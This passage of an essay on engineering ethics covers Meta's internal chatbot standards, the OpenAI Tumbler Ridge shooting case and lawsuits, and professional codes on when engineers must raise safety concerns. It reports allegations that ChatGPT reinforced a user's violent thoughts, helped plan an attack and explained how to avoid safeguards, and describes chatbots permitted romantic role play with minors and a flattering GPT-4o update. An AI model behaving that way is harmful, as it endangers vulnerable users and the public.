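Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages about flirting and romantic role play with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and said those policies prohibited sexualised role play between adults and minors. If so, Meta had two contradictory sets of written rules, and an engineer could follow one while breaking the other. Stone admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta did not revise other passages that Reuters had questioned,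 and it had no comment on one that let the chatbot argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

In a letter to Meta, US Senator Edward Markey pointed out that the company purportedly bars children from its platforms, yet its standards repeatedly used children in their examples.

Some staff had objected long before Reuters saw the document. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes internal messages that New Mexico's attorney general obtained for a lawsuit accusing Meta of failing to protect children. A court in the state made them public in January 2026. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that it was neither "advisable or defensible" to market a product that created romantic characters under 18 for adults. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that safety staff should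 push to block this because "it sexualizes minors". Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, feared that sexual conversation might become teenagers' main use of the companions, and asked whether Meta wanted its products to be known for that.

The filings contain no messages written by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, so his views come from other people's notes. One employee reported that Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers, and to stop adults from using characters under 18 for romance. Sinha and Davis seem to have prevailed on the second point. But according to notes of a meeting on 20 February 2024, Zuckerberg wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed". In March an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls and that the managers of the AI products had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. Stone accused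 the state of cherry-picking and said that even these documents showed Zuckerberg had ordered that explicit AIs be unavailable to younger users.

Sinha argued that Meta should not build the product, while the managers were weighing safety against adults' freedom to choose, and no test could settle that disagreement. Meta announced tools to give parents more control in October 2025. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reports that in January 2026 Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters until a version with those controls was ready. By then the New Mexico case was about to go to trial. Communicate Online's *Meta halts AI chatbot interactions for teens amid child safety scrutiny* reports that the new characters are to keep to subjects such as education, sports and hobbies. Meta took almost two years to reach a position close to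 the one its safety staff had argued for in March 2024.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

Companies also check how people use a model after release. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT user in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. OpenAI banned the account and did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the user, who was 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself.

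About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed violent ChatGPT logs, and some urged senior managers to contact Canadian police, according to *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, The Decoder's summary of reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. A company spokeswoman told the newspaper that the activity had not met OpenAI's threshold for a report, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

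OpenAI confirmed the outline of these events in a letter to the Canadian government dated 26 February. Its vice-president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), wrote that human reviewers had considered whether to refer the account to law enforcement and "did not identify credible and imminent planning". OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who returned, but it missed this user's second account, which the company found only after police released her name. O'Leary added that, under its revised criteria, OpenAI would refer the first account if it discovered the account now. In April, Altman apologised to the town in a letter to its newspaper. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

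NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) describes seven lawsuits that victims and families filed in San Francisco on 29 April, which accuse OpenAI of negligence and of supplying a defective product. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reported that another thirty people who were at the school sued on 2 September and gave a more specific account of who made the decision. The government of British Columbia also sued later that month. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that in December the plaintiffs filed amended complaints quoting the chats, and OpenAI's motion to dismiss the cases became public.

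| Question | What plaintiffs allege | What OpenAI says |
|---|---|---|
| What did its reviewers conclude? | Its investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police, and the company rejected this twice | Reviewers did not find planning that met the threshold |
| Who made the decision? | Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, or someone under him, with Altman's approval | Neither Lehane nor Altman was involved |
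| Why? | To protect OpenAI's reputation and valuation | Public relations, politics and valuation played no part |
| What about the second account? | OpenAI failed to act on it | OpenAI did not know about it until after the shooting |
| What did ChatGPT do? | It reinforced violent thoughts, helped with planning and explained how to avoid safeguards | It refused more than 1,800 prompts and suggested professional help more than 500 times |

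No court has ruled on these allegations, and a hearing on OpenAI's motion is due on 11 February 2027. The claim about Lehane is the weakest. The plaintiffs in at least one complaint make it "on information and belief", meaning they believe it but have no direct knowledge. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" and said the investigators report to him. In the statement Bond quotes, Kwon disputes who decided and why, but does not deny that investigators recommended a referral.

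NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that the user asked more than 100 questions about explosives and modifying guns, and that ChatGPT treated them as routine. OpenAI says the plaintiffs quote selectively. The two accounts could both be true. A model can refuse 1,800 prompts and still give dangerous answers to others, so the number of refusals doesn't show whether its other answers were safe.

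In the April complaints, the plaintiffs blame GPT-4o in particular, saying it was built to "accept, reinforce, and elaborate users' violent thoughts". OpenAI had withdrawn the flattering update by the end of April 2025, more than a month before it flagged this account, so the plaintiffs have to show that the ordinary version was defective. They also say that changes in autumn 2025 made violent material easier to obtain. OpenAI replies that the user complained about the newer model after a series of safe responses, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

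### Was the threshold wrong, or its application?

The Next Web (2026) reports that the employees who reviewed the account saw signs of "an imminent risk of serious harm to others", wording very close to OpenAI's own threshold. So they may have thought that the account met that threshold and that their managers were applying it too strictly, rather than that the threshold should be lower.

O'Leary's letter suggests that the fault was more likely in the rule. She wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible because a user who poses an imminent risk may not discuss the "target, means, and timing" of an attack with ChatGPT. The older criteria apparently gave more weight to those details. If so, they relied on the domain assumption that a person about to attack would tell the chatbot whom, how and when. Reviewers could apply such a rule correctly and still miss a dangerous user.

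There is a serious case for a high threshold for reporting users to the police. Suppose that 50 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users were preparing a deadly attack, and that reviewers identified 45 of them but also wrongly selected one in 100,000 of the rest. (These rates are invented.) The police would receive about 5,045 names, more than 99% of them belonging to people who were not planning anything. Many would have been writing fiction or describing thoughts they would never act on. A visit from armed police can be dangerous to someone in distress, and people who expect one may stop confiding in a chatbot that might persuade them to get help.

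The argument also concerns privacy. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) notes that people discuss violence with ChatGPT for historical, political and personal reasons, and says the company wants to allow this. After the shooting, the Canadian law professor Michael Geist argued in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026) that AI companies should be open about how they handle such cases instead of reporting more of them to the police. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told NPR that the causes of an atrocity are often unclear and that strict regulation could make chatbots less useful to people who need them.

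These arguments support a high threshold in general better than they support the decision of June 2025. The false alarms in the example come from screening hundreds of millions of people. By the time OpenAI's staff debated this account, an automated system had flagged it and people had read the chats in context, so a false alarm was much less likely, though nobody can say by how much. It is also uncertain whether a report would have prevented the shooting. Police had already visited the user's home over mental health concerns and had at one point removed guns from it. The plaintiffs argue that officers with that history would have taken a referral seriously, but those earlier interventions did not prevent the attack.

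### What OpenAI has changed since

OpenAI still refers cases to police only when it sees an imminent and credible risk, but it no longer expects a user to have named a target, a method and a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The company promised Canada a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. In April 2026 it announced a feature that would let adult users name someone for ChatGPT to notify if the user seemed to need support, which would give OpenAI an option short of calling the police.

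Some people don't want to leave the decision to the company. Eby has asked for a national threshold for reports by AI companies. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, wants laws that make reporting mandatory, and told NPR that he had seen only "incompetence and greed" from the company. One of the April lawsuits seeks a court order requiring OpenAI to alert police about anyone its systems identify as posing a "real-world risk of violence", Newsday reported. Such an order would drop the requirement that the risk be imminent, which could produce a great many reports.

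The disagreement inside OpenAI seems to have extended beyond this one account. According to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, the *Wall Street Journal* later reported that the company typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year to law enforcement, and that some staff had pushed for more referrals while its legal team argued for users' privacy.

Loosening the criteria also raises the question of whether OpenAI should recheck accounts it had reviewed under the old ones. O'Leary wrote that work on the criteria had begun "several months ago", which may well have been before the shooting. If the new criteria were in force by then, rechecking accounts banned for violence might have led OpenAI to refer this one in time. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in March that OpenAI had agreed to recheck its earlier cases and report any that now qualified. When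 BetaKit asked the company for its article *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, a spokesperson described the new criteria but did not specifically confirm that OpenAI would apply them to old cases.

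## What do engineering codes of ethics require when the specification is met?

The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) has had a Board of Ethical Review since 1954. The Board publishes opinions on what the society's code of ethics requires of engineers in hypothetical cases. Case 96-4 concerns an engineer who still had a reason to doubt their software after it passed its tests.

### Case 96-4

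NSPE's opinion *Software Design Testing* concerns software for operating facilities that affect public health, such as nuclear plants and water quality systems. Extensive tests show that the software is safe under existing standards, but the engineer knows that a standards body is about to release draft standards that the software may not meet. Further tests would probably settle whether to go ahead, but they would delay the software by at least six months. The company would lose money and fall behind its competitors, and the public's utility rates would rise significantly in the meantime. Managers are eager to satisfy their clients but also want to be sure that the software is safe, so they ask the engineer whether it needs more testing.

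The Board concluded that the engineer must explain why the tests are necessary and recommend them. It accepted that engineers always have to balance safety against cost and called the financial pressures "clearly important factors", but it thought they should be considered "separate and apart" from the decision on what to recommend. The engineer should write a technical report on the results so far and the new test procedure so the company can make an informed decision.

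This separation has a practical benefit. If engineers quietly allow for the cost before they make a recommendation, managers see no technical case for testing and can't tell that cost was the reason. A similar problem may arise whenever engineers guess what their managers will pay for. The separation is harder to apply to the rise in utility rates, which harms the public and not just the company, but engineers have no special knowledge of utility rates and can reasonably leave others to weigh the increase.

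At Boeing, the June 2016 meeting on MCAS asked for no more tests, so senior managers had no technical recommendation to weigh.

Case 96-4 is easier than most real cases because the company asked for the engineer's opinion. The Board did not say what the engineer should do if the company read the report and refused to pay for the tests.

### If the company refuses

NSPE's code requires engineers to notify their employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate" if their judgement is overruled "under circumstances that endanger life or property". It is unclear whether this rule would apply if the company in Case 96-4 refused to run the tests its engineer wants. The engineer generally believes the software is safe, and wants the tests to check. Without them, nobody learns whether the software endangers anyone, and the engineer cannot show that the rule applies.

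The Board considered an actual refusal in a later NSPE opinion. A new consumer product had passed the company's standard safety tests, but an engineer noticed that it performed inconsistently and thought this raised unusual safety concerns. The company rejected further tests because of the cost and delay, and the engineer later resigned. A year after that, a government agency announced a hearing on safety standards for such products, and the engineer wondered whether to testify.

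The Board thought the company's refusal was "not unreasonable" because no government or industry standard specifically covered the product. It also noted that the engineer had pointed to inconsistent performance rather than a clear danger. The engineer could testify if competent and truthful, and if the testimony broke no confidentiality agreement. An engineer who believed in good faith that the products were unsafe should tell the appropriate agency.

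The Board's argument based on the lack of a standard is weak. A new kind of product often has no standard of its own because people have not yet learned how it can hurt anyone, which is a reason to test it more. The point about evidence is stronger, because inconsistent performance may be harmless. The condition about confidentiality could also defeat the purpose of testifying, since the agency presumably most needs the data on how the product performed.

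The Board demanded more of the engineer in Case 09-1, which it describes in NSPE's *Duty to Report Observations to Higher Management*. A hospital group was connecting commercial software to intensive care equipment, including patient monitors. The group was behind schedule and considering reducing testing. A young software engineer argued against the reduction, with some effect, but was left with the clear impression that speaking up had hurt their prospects at the hospital.

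The Board said the engineer should keep trying to explain the risks to the group, then to hospital administrators, and then through every appropriate internal route up to the hospital's governing body. If that failed, the engineer "may be required" to report to an outside authority. Nobody had shown that this system was dangerous either. The Board was probably stricter because poor testing could gravely endanger intensive care patients, and because the group wanted to drop tests it would otherwise have done, whereas the consumer products company had only declined to add some. The stakes are at least as high for nuclear plant software, so an engineer whose company refused the tests in Case 96-4 would have good reason to follow the same steps.

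### How compliance changes the argument

The case for raising a concern is much easier to make when a rule has been broken. NSPE's *Public Welfare* recounts Case 76-4, in which a corporation wanted a permit to discharge waste into a body of water. It hired a consulting engineer, who found that the discharge would lower the water's quality below the legal standard. The corporation paid the engineer in full, asked for no written report, and later presented data at a public hearing to support its claim that the discharge met the standard.

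The Board concluded that the engineer had to report the findings to the pollution authority. It presumed that failing to meet a legal minimum is "detrimental to the public health and safety", so the engineer did not have to prove that the waste would make anyone ill. An engineer worried about a compliant system cannot rely on that presumption and has to show the danger in some other way.

The Board has not stated this as a general rule, but its firmest instructions to go outside the organisation came when something had failed a legal standard, a building code or a test. In an early NSPE opinion, an automated mass transport system failed its final tests and the manufacturer shipped it without telling the client. The Board decided that the engineer in charge should first make every effort within the company, then tell the company what he intended to do, and then inform the client and the authorities.

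In Case 89-7 the Board put public safety above confidentiality. An owner who was selling a 60-year-old apartment building hired an engineer to check its structure and write a confidential report. The structure was sound, but the owner told the engineer about electrical and mechanical faults that violated applicable codes. The engineer warned the owner that the faults could injure the occupants and mentioned the conversation briefly in the report, but did not tell any public authority. The Board thought it was unethical not to do so. NSPE's code forbids engineers to reveal a client's information without consent unless the law or the code itself authorises or requires it, and in this case the code's duty to protect the public required it.

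An engineer could apply the same reasoning to a building that met every code and was still dangerous. But the owner in Case 89-7 had admitted to specific violations. An engineer who only suspected a hazard that the codes had overlooked would be closer to the position of the consumer products engineer, whom the Board told to respect confidentiality agreements.

The Board also sometimes criticizes engineers for acting too quickly. In Case 08-10, an engineer at a medical equipment company examined an infant respirator and thought a relief valve might be in the wrong place, which could expose an infant's lungs to dangerously high pressure. Fixing it would have stopped production for part of a week. The engineer told a manager, and a month later learned that nothing had changed and that hundreds of new respirators were on the market. The manager said a design team was still looking into it. The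 engineer replied that they would report the problem to the federal regulator unless the company acted promptly.

The Board called this reply unethical and "essentially" a threat. The engineer was not an expert on respirators, nobody had reported an incident, and the engineer had not found out what the design team was doing. The engineer should have asked the team first, gone higher in the company if nothing meaningful was happening, and considered outside authorities only if that failed. The transport engineer was also supposed to announce that he intended to go to outside authorities, but only after exhausting the internal routes.

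This seems harsh given that the possible victims were infants and the repair was cheap. The case also shows a weakness in NSPE's rule about being overruled, because a manager who keeps studying a problem never overrules anyone. The Board's phrase "no meaningful action" helps, since it allows an engineer to treat a long enough delay as a refusal, but the Board did not say how long the delay must be.

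Engineers have more freedom to decide whether to pursue a concern when it is about money. In Case 82-5, NSPE considered an engineer on defence projects who urged managers to reject a subcontractor's work because it would cause excessive cost and delay. The managers refused, and after further memos the engineer received a critical note on file and three months' probation. The Board found that the engineer had no duty to keep pressing the issue or report it, but had "an ethical right to do so as a matter of personal conscience". It still treated the case as covered by the code, because public spending affects public welfare.

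It is unclear how the codes apply to some harms from chatbots. A lonely user's dependence on ChatGPT, or a child's romantic conversation with one of Meta's chatbots, may not endanger "life or property", so the rule about being overruled would support an engineer worried about these harms less than one worried about a valve. But both clearly affect people's welfare, which NSPE's code also tells engineers to hold paramount, so an engineer could still argue for a duty to act.

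### What the computing codes add

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computing professionals, defines harm more broadly. Its code of ethics counts unjustified "physical or mental injury" as harm, along with damage to property, reputation and the environment (ACM, 2018). Its booklet on the code describes a reading app that can enlarge text for people with poor sight, as required, but has instructions for doing so in tiny print. ACM calls the app "an ethical failure, although it meets the technical requirement".

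Section 1.2 of the ACM code requires computing professionals to report "any signs of system risks" that could lead to harm. If managers fail to reduce a risk, a professional may have to "blow the whistle". ACM also warns that "capricious or misguided reporting of risks can itself be harmful", and asks professionals to assess the situation carefully before they report. The philosophers Richard De George and Michael Davis have proposed more exact conditions for whistleblowing than the code does.

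The ACM code's instructions to report signs of risk and to assess them carefully first can conflict, since a sign is much weaker evidence than a finding, and a careful assessment may take longer than the release schedule allows. The code should probably be read as requiring little assessment before an engineer mentions a sign to the team and a great deal before they tell a journalist, but this is not explicit in the code.

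Two other sections of the ACM code are relevant to systems that have passed their tests. Under Section 2.5, developers should take "extraordinary care" with the risks of machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its developers must reassess them frequently as the system evolves in use, or not deploy it. Section 3.7 covers systems that become part of society's infrastructure. Where appropriate standards of care do not exist, professionals have a duty to ensure that someone develops them. NSPE's Board, by contrast, treated a missing standard as a reason to excuse the consumer products company.

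ACM and the IEEE Computer Society share a *Code of Ethics* for software engineers, which dates from 1999. Under clause 1.03, engineers should approve software only if they have "a well-founded belief that it is safe ..." and will not reduce people's quality of life or privacy or damage the environment. Safety, meeting the specification and passing tests are therefore separate conditions. Under clause 3.08, engineers should also ensure that specifications "satisfy the users requirements", which is a matter of validation.

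The requirement of a well-founded belief matters most when evidence is missing. In the consumer products case, the engineer who doubted the product lacked proof, and the company went ahead. Under clause 1.03, the person approving the product would need positive grounds for thinking it safe. OpenAI had not tested its GPT-4o update for sycophancy, so it is hard to see what grounds anyone could have had for a well-founded belief on that point.

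The clause covers only people who approve software, and many engineers on a large project approve only a small part of it. For everyone else, the main duty is in clause 1.04, which requires them to tell "appropriate persons or authorities" about any actual or potential danger they reasonably believe the software poses. All the clauses on the public interest apply only "as appropriate".

The June 2020 code of the wider IEEE is shorter, and commits members "to disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment". The word "might" sets a low threshold, and the duty applies whether or not the system meets its specification. But the clause does not specify whom to tell, and it has no equivalent of ACM's warning about misguided reports.

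### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

In February 2026 the Engineering Council, which regulates the profession in the UK, published a new statement of ethical principles with the Royal Academy of Engineering. According to CIHT's *Engineering ethics updated to meet a new era of challenges* (2026), the most notable change is a fifth principle on responsibility for the future of technology, society and the environment. Under this principle, the Engineering Council's *Statement of Ethical Principles* (2026) asks engineers to consider fully the risks of AI and autonomous technologies, to anticipate misuse, and to "apply precaution proportionately where potential harms are serious or irreversible". The statement describes its principles as "not rules", and asks engineers to do these things only as far as is reasonably practicable.

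The Engineering Council's *Guidance on Whistleblowing* (2025) may be more useful to an engineer with a specific concern. It recognises an ethical responsibility to act on a "material and unmanaged risk", and for engineers it interprets risk as "inadequate quantification and management of risk". On that definition, an engineer can object that nobody has measured a risk, without having to show that the risk is high. This makes the definition well suited to concerns about gaps in a specification. Engineers who fail in their professional obligations may face discipline from their institution and removal from the council's register.

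In April 2026 the Institution of Civil Engineers extended its code of conduct to technologies such as AI. According to ICE (2026), the new guidance is about maintaining integrity and accountability when using such tools. That will help an engineer who uses an AI system to design a bridge, but it does not directly address whether to release the AI system itself.

The American codes have changed less. NSPE's history of its code (2026) lists no amendments on AI and none after 2019, when it added a duty to treat people with dignity and without discrimination. However, NSPE's Board of Ethical Review has applied the existing code to an engineer's use of AI, in a case announced in FL PE Matters' *New Board of Ethical Review Cases Available* (2025).

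### An enforceable duty in Ontario

In Ontario, Canada, an engineer can lose the right to practise for keeping quiet about a danger. *Professional Misconduct*, from the licensing body Professional Engineers Ontario, reproduces the regulation that defines engineers' offences. One offence is failing to correct or report a situation that the engineer "believes may endanger the safety or the welfare of the public". The duty depends on what the engineer believes, so an engineer who thinks a system is dangerous must correct or report the danger even if the system meets its specification. An engineer who avoids forming a belief might escape this clause, but a separate clause on negligence could still apply.

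Under another clause, engineers who are responsible for the technical adequacy of work commit misconduct if a non-technical authority overrules them and they fail to explain clearly to their employer the consequences of the proposed deviation. This duty resembles the one in Case 96-4, but breaching it carries a penalty. Under the Government of Ontario's *Professional Engineers Act* (1990), a discipline committee can revoke a licence, suspend it for up to 24 months or impose a fine of up to $5,000. These duties bind engineers because they are in the regulation, whereas breaching PEO's code of ethics is not misconduct by itself.

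PEO enforces the regulation. Engineering Dimensions' *Decision and Reasons* (2024) describes a case from 2021 about machines at a car parts factory. In 2015 an engineering firm found that one of them lacked sufficient safeguards. The manufacturer told the factory that, in the view of another firm, Trinus Engineering, the inspector was going "above and beyond the requirements to pass". In 2017 a machine pinched an operator's finger. The next year an engineer at Trinus certified a new machine of the same model as compliant, although another reviewer had just found it deficient. The factory's project manager complained to PEO.

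The Trinus engineer admitted failing to assess important risks, including those of loading and unloading parts. The committee found the engineer and the firm guilty of negligence, of failing to make reasonable provision for people's safety, and of failing to make responsible provision for complying with standards. The case shows that PEO can discipline an engineer for signing a certificate of compliance after a poor assessment. It is not an example of PEO punishing silence about a compliant system, because the machine did not meet the standards and the committee made no finding under the clause about failing to report a danger.

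Ontario engineers may also report other engineers' misconduct or incompetence but don't have to, according to Engineers Canada's *Guideline on the Duty to Report*. British Columbia requires a report when an engineer's practice may pose a risk of significant harm, and protects the person reporting from retaliation. Engineers Canada advises that the risk should come from a failure to meet the profession's standards, not from dangers inherent in the field. For example, a nuclear engineer who meets those standards and keeps the risk within generally accepted levels will probably face no action. This kind of duty may therefore not require a report when the accepted standards overlook a hazard, although Ontario's clause about dangerous situations could still apply.

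### How much force do the codes have?

Most software and AI engineers hold no engineering licence, so rules like Ontario's do not apply to them. Membership in ACM or IEEE is voluntary, and an expelled member can continue to write software. Under its enforcement procedures, ACM investigates complaints only about its own members.

NSPE's Board does not punish engineers, because its cases are hypothetical. Licensed engineers in the US answer to state boards, whose codes of conduct "intersect" with NSPE's, according to NSPE's *More Ethics Resources*. A private society also has limited power over the market. NSPE once banned competitive bidding in its code, arguing that engineers competing on price would compromise safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected that defence under antitrust law, and the society removed the ban. If safety requires a restraint on competition, the restraint has to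 come from lawful standards and regulation.

Defenders can reply that punishment is not the codes' main purpose. The preamble to the joint code for software engineers describes it as a foundation "to which individuals within teams and the team as a whole can appeal", and as a way to help define what managers may not properly ask for. The code tells managers not to ask engineers to breach it and not to punish anyone for expressing ethical concerns about a project. NSPE's Board similarly decided in Case 65-12 that engineers who believed a product was unsafe were justified in refusing to work on it, though it expected that they might lose their jobs.

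I think this reply is right as far as it goes.

Citing a code of ethics can keep an engineer's refusal from looking like stubbornness, because the engineer can say that any competent colleague would have to refuse too. That argument persuades only colleagues and managers who accept the code, and one experiment with software developers suggests that reading a code does little to change their decisions. Inside a company, an engineer may do better to cite a written rule that managers have already accepted, such as OpenAI's Model Spec.

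## How strong must a concern be before an engineer raises it?

The codes require engineers to report signs of risk, but they don't specify how probable a danger must be before the duty begins. No single threshold would work, because engineers' requests have very different consequences. A question takes a colleague a few minutes to answer, while halting a release can cost a company millions and deprive customers of something they need. The engineer in NSPE's Case 96-4 generally thought the software was safe but still had a duty to recommend more tests. That makes sense if recommending a test requires much weaker evidence than recommending a halt.

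### A worked example

The figures here are purely illustrative. Suppose that a hazard would cost $200 million if it is real, and that an engineer can ask for one of four things:

| Request | Cost | Chance of preventing the loss if the hazard is real | Pays if the hazard is more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer from the designer | $1,000 | 1% | 0.05% |
| A review | $0.4 million | 25% | 0.8% |
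| A delay for new tests | $4 million | 50% | 4% |
| A halt and redesign | $20 million | 100% | 10% |

The request is worth making when p × q × L > C, where p is the probability that the hazard is real, q is the chance that the request prevents the loss, L is the loss and C is the cost of the request. The threshold for p is therefore C / (q × L). For the review, that is 0.4 / (0.25 × 200), or 0.8%.

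Suppose the engineer puts the probability at 2%. A review would save $1 million on average and cost $0.4 million. A halt would save $4 million on average but cost $20 million, so the engineer should ask for the review. Even at 11%, when a halt would be better than doing nothing, the review is the better first request. The halt becomes the better request only above about 13%.

An engineer who asks for a review when a hazard has a 2% chance of being real will usually be wrong. In 50 such cases, about 49 will be false alarms. The reviews will cost $20 million altogether, but a one-in-four chance of catching the one real hazard is worth $50 million. A manager who counts only the false alarms will think this engineer has poor judgement.

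A review also changes the probability of a hazard. Suppose reviewers wrongly report a hazard in 1% of cases where there is none. If they report one here, the probability rises from 2% to about 34%, which easily justifies a halt. If they find nothing, it falls only to about 1.5%, because this kind of review misses three out of four real hazards. A second review would still be worthwhile at 1.5%, provided the new reviewers looked for different things.

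### Where the arithmetic falls short

The example assumes that a company may trade any loss against delay, including deaths. As the philosopher Hansson (2004) explains in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, people usually defend such averages by arguing that chance evens out over many decisions. If a region can expect 300 road deaths a year with compulsory seat belts and 400 without, making belts compulsory will save about 100 people a year. But chance can't even out over a single decision about a rare event. Hansson compares a 0.1% chance of killing 50 people with a 10% chance of killing one. The first has fewer expected deaths, but someone who faces the choice only once has no compelling reason to go by the average.

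A company could reply that it handles hundreds of concerns a year, so the average does matter. Hansson accepts this for rules that cover many similar decisions, but not for catastrophes so large that no number of good decisions could make up for them.

Adding up harms and benefits also hides who bears them. When Uber stopped putting a second person in its test cars, the company could run more cars, and pedestrians who had not agreed to the tests bore more of the risk. An engineer can reasonably ask for a review at a lower probability of harm when the possible victims are bystanders than when they are investors who chose the risk and will share the profit. Consent can't be a strict requirement, though, since every driver imposes some risk on strangers, and Hansson points out that nobody could do anything if everyone had a veto.

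Often the engineer can't say whether the probability of a hazard is 2% or 0.2%, and in the example that difference determines whether a review is worthwhile. Hansson observes that people normally treat unlikely things as false until the stakes change. Someone who has checked a revolver may say it is unloaded but still refuse to let anyone point it at their head and pull the trigger. An engineer can ask whether the team is confident that the hazard's probability is below the 0.8% threshold. If nobody can give a good reason for that confidence, the review is probably worth having.

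### Precaution and its critics

The precautionary principle is a more general answer to unknown probabilities. The legal scholar Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, quotes a weak and a strong version. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Declaration, which came out of a meeting of environmentalists in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. (Engineers and managers also disagreed about the burden of proof before the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.)

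Sunstein agrees that even a low risk may justify regulation, but he objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so a rule against creating risks forbids every option. He thinks people find the principle workable only because they overlook some of the risks and notice losses more than benefits they never received.

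Withholding a useful technology can kill people. Japan cut its nuclear power production after the Fukushima accident of 2011, and electricity became more expensive, which can lead people to heat their homes less. Extrapolating their results to the whole country, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi estimate in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* that the higher prices probably caused more deaths within four years than the accident did. Most of the accident's toll also came from a precaution, the evacuation, which caused an estimated 1,232 deaths, compared with a projected 130 from radiation. The officials who ordered the evacuation could not have known those numbers.

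Suppose, in another invented case, that a new braking system would prevent 12 deaths a year but has a 2% chance of containing a defect that would kill 30 people. Halting it for six months would save 0.6 lives on average but allow six deaths that the system would have prevented. A review that ran alongside the release would allow none of those six deaths. The critics' argument is therefore much stronger against halts and bans than against questions and reviews, which mostly cost the company money.

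### The cost of raising too much

An engineer who raises too many weak concerns can make other engineers' concerns less effective, because reviewers who have read 40 vague warnings will probably skim the next one. Suppose reviewers in the first example become so inattentive that reviewing a real hazard leads to a fix only 5% of the time instead of 25%. The threshold for a review then rises from 0.8% to 4%, so the concern at 2% no longer justifies one.

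Engineers have limited attention. Hansson notes that they typically question a few parts of a design at a time and take the rest on trust for the moment. If a team has time for ten reviews a quarter, the main drawback of reviewing an eleventh concern is that another goes unreviewed. Vague worries are especially likely to displace better ones because nobody can show that they are wrong, so they are never fully dismissed.

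Even a vague concern can be worth raising, since the testers who thought OpenAI's GPT-4o update "felt" slightly off were right. An engineer with a vague concern can usually spend an hour making it checkable, for instance by finding out which release test covers the behaviour. If that doesn't work, mentioning the concern to a colleague still takes little effort, and a formal request for a review can wait for better evidence.

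### What lowers the threshold

Severe harm lowers the threshold. If the loss in the example were $2 billion, a review would pay for itself at a probability of 0.08%. Irreversible harm lowers it further, because better evidence may come too late to prevent the harm. Nobody can undo the collapse of a building, for example, while OpenAI could withdraw a flattering model in about a day.

Other features make the existing safety evidence less reassuring. If the specification omits some group of people, such as pedestrians away from a crosswalk, probably nobody has estimated the risk to them, and the low risk figure in the safety analysis doesn't cover them. The evidence is also weaker when a domain assumption is false. Tests based on a four-second pilot reaction time are poor evidence about pilots who take ten seconds, so an engineer who learns of the slower reaction should be about as worried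 as if nobody had run those tests.

Passing a test also provides no reassurance about a hazard that the test could not detect. Hansson imagines exposing 1,000 people to a chemical that raises their rate of lung cancer from 10% to 10.5%. Five more people get cancer, but statisticians can't distinguish the increase from chance. As a rule of thumb, Hansson says, studies of human populations reliably detect only relative increases in risk of about 10% or more. For a common fatal disease, such studies could miss one extra death for every 100 people exposed, whereas the risks usually proposed as tolerable are one in 100,000 or one in a million. Software tests can have the same weakness. If 1,000 people try a chatbot and none comes to harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, which would be 1.5 million people among 500 million users.

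Finally, evidence that decision-makers lack is more likely to change their decision than evidence they have already weighed. Boeing's chief project engineer approved MCAS without knowing about the ten-second result, and telling him would have taken only an email.

### What LeMessurier calculated about Citicorp Center

Citicorp Center, a 59-storey Manhattan tower that opened in 1977, is a hard case for any threshold because William LeMessurier, the engineer who raised the alarm, may have been mistaken. He designed the tower's steel frame. A church occupied one corner of the site, so he stood the tower on four columns at the middle of its sides, with diagonal braces to carry the loads down to them.

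New York's 1970 building code specified wind pressures that rose from 20 pounds per square foot near the ground to 35 above 600 feet, according to *Blown Away*, an article by an engineer at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. By that account, designers had to consider only wind blowing straight at a building's face, though this is open to some dispute. Kremer, in *(Re)Examining the Citicorp Case*, notes that until late 1968 the city had required frames to resist wind "from any direction", and quotes an engineer who thought the newer code still implied this.

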